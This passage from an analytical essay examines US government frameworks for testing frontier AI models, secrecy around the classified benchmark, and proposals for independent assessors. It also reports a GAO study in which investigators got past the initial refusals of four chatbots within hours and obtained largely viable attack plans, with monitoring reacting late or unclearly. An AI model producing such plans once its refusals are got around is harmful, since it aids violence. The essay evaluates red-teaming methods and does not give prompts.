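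The label has few direct consequences under the order. It would have a much greater effect if officials later used it to decide which models needed export controls. Tom's Hardware reported that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared that the government's role in choosing trusted partners would let it punish companies it was in conflict with.

### Capability or safeguards

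The order calls for the benchmark to measure capability (C). It does not mention jailbreaks or safeguards, so it leaves open whether testers should use a version of the model without safeguards. If they did, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would get the same score.

The government has people who test safeguards. According to ExecutiveGov, the renamed CAISI helped write guidance on AI incidents in October 2026, drawing on its experience with secure tests of frontier models and their safeguards. The role of such tests in the framework is not public. A framework that measured only capability would give equally capable models the same label, even if one was well defended and the other poorly defended.

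The order would not have prevented the June dispute either. It describes a review before release, and Amazon found its bypass after release. The order has no procedure for deciding what to do when someone jailbreaks a model that the public is already using.

### The framework since August

The agencies met their August 1 deadline. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete and that companies would discuss it at an August 4 meeting, but gave no details. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, described the tests as gauging models' offensive abilities before release, which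 again suggests that they measure C.

The White House told major developers that the programme would not include open-weight models, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). This exclusion is strange because a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after release, so testing it beforehand is the last chance to act on a problem. CAISI can still test these models by itself, as it did with GLM-5.2, but only after publication unless the developer cooperates. The NSA seems to want broader coverage, as a senior official there wanted access to "all" AI models by late August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

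At least two companies have used the process. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the experience "productive", CBS News reported. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September and said it was taking part in the voluntary process, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. It planned a wider release only after US agencies and a small group of partners had finished testing, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet*.

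Google also said it would give trusted defenders a version of Argon without cyber safeguards. A capability test is the right test for those users' access, and the remaining risk depends on who they are and how well they protect that access.

### What outsiders can check

The government has some good reasons for secrecy. If it published the benchmark's tasks, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would become much less informative. Publishing tasks based on unrepaired flaws would also help attackers. Neither is a reason to withhold how many attempts testers made, which version of the model they used or whether its safeguards were on.

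Those details can change what a result means. In late 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had completed the institute's hardest simulated network attack in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. AISI also disclosed that a setup error had given the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Readers can therefore treat the result as evidence about what the models do once inside a network, but as much weaker evidence that they could get in. If the NSA made the same mistake in its classified benchmark, outsiders would not know to adjust for it.

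American officials had begun to publish less before the framework existed. In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed the details of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In June, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raised reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Any such halt was incomplete, because CAISI later published assessments of GLM-5.2 and, with UK AISI, of Kimi K3. Both assessments were mainly about Chinese models.

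On September 1 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for information about what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Berg 2026, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). It wanted the unclassified parts by the end of the month, including the framework's text, the names of the participants and the criteria for access to models (TecnoAndroid, *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*). A White House spokesperson said that although the framework, unlike the benchmark, is not classified, this did not mean everyone would get to see it.

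The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the White House's cyber office later declined to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without the criteria, outsiders cannot check whether the government treats equally capable models alike, which was one of the complaints about the June order.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to check the tests without publishing them. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody else with the right expertise can catch errors. It recommends federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. The centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers.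 NIST would publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners, and government agencies would keep the final decision.

Such assessors would probably catch technical mistakes like a faulty test environment. But they would be less independent of the government than of the companies, because many of them work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

The AI safety accord that several developers signed with the White House in September may provide another kind of outside check. The developers agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But the controls described in the article are meant to stop models from entering computer systems unexpectedly, which is a different problem from users getting past a refusal.

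### The GAO's test of four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran its own jailbreak test in the spring of 2026 and published the results on November 18. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. GAO tested the public versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the developers, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The versions, which were older than Fable 5, included Claude 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026).

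GAO investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a bombing scenario and two to a scenario about a physical attack on the electrical grid. Neither scenario involved hacking. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that all four refused at first, but the investigators got past the safeguards and obtained usable information from each in under 12 hours. The investigators checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged them "largely viable". GAO withheld its prompts and did not reveal which chatbot had produced which plan.

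The answers contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date that did not match the intended event, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). For safety, the investigators changed some of their checks and did not test every instruction.

GAO's result is closest to J, the one of the three success rates that measures what a tester can get through the safeguards with a stated amount of effort. It is an imprecise measure of J because the investigators built the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that the report did not always separate these, so a reader cannot tell how much of a viable plan came from the model.

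GAO did not measure B or C. Measuring C would have required versions of the chatbots without safeguards. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over ordinary internet searches. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the investigation's scope. Without one, the test cannot show how much the jailbreaks added to what an attacker could already find.

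GAO also ran only one test on each chatbot, and agreed with Anthropic that this was too few for statistical significance or for comparing the companies. Even if the four tests are treated as repeated trials of the same thing, four successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 47%, at 95% confidence. Assigning the scenarios at random does not make the companies comparable, because one chatbot may have received an easier scenario.

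The test produced some evidence about monitoring. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the conversations, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. These results are worrying for developers who rely on monitoring to stop a jailbreak before it does harm, even though the models tested were older.

If a successful jailbreak were enough to justify withdrawing a model, GAO's findings would have justified withdrawing all four. Hassan instead called for legislation, and Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that she planned hearings in the new Congress, where she was due to lead the Senate's homeland security committee. GAO's evidence supports asking companies to strengthen their safeguards, since the safeguards on all four models failed. It supports restricting a particular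 model much more weakly, because the case for a restriction depends on how much the model adds to what an attacker could do by other means.

The companies replied that they had improved their safeguards since the spring. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the requests that had produced 325 of the answers and reported that the newer model generally refused more often or gave safer answers. No independent party has checked this result. The test also used prompts that the investigators had written for an older model, and an attacker targeting Astra would write new ones.
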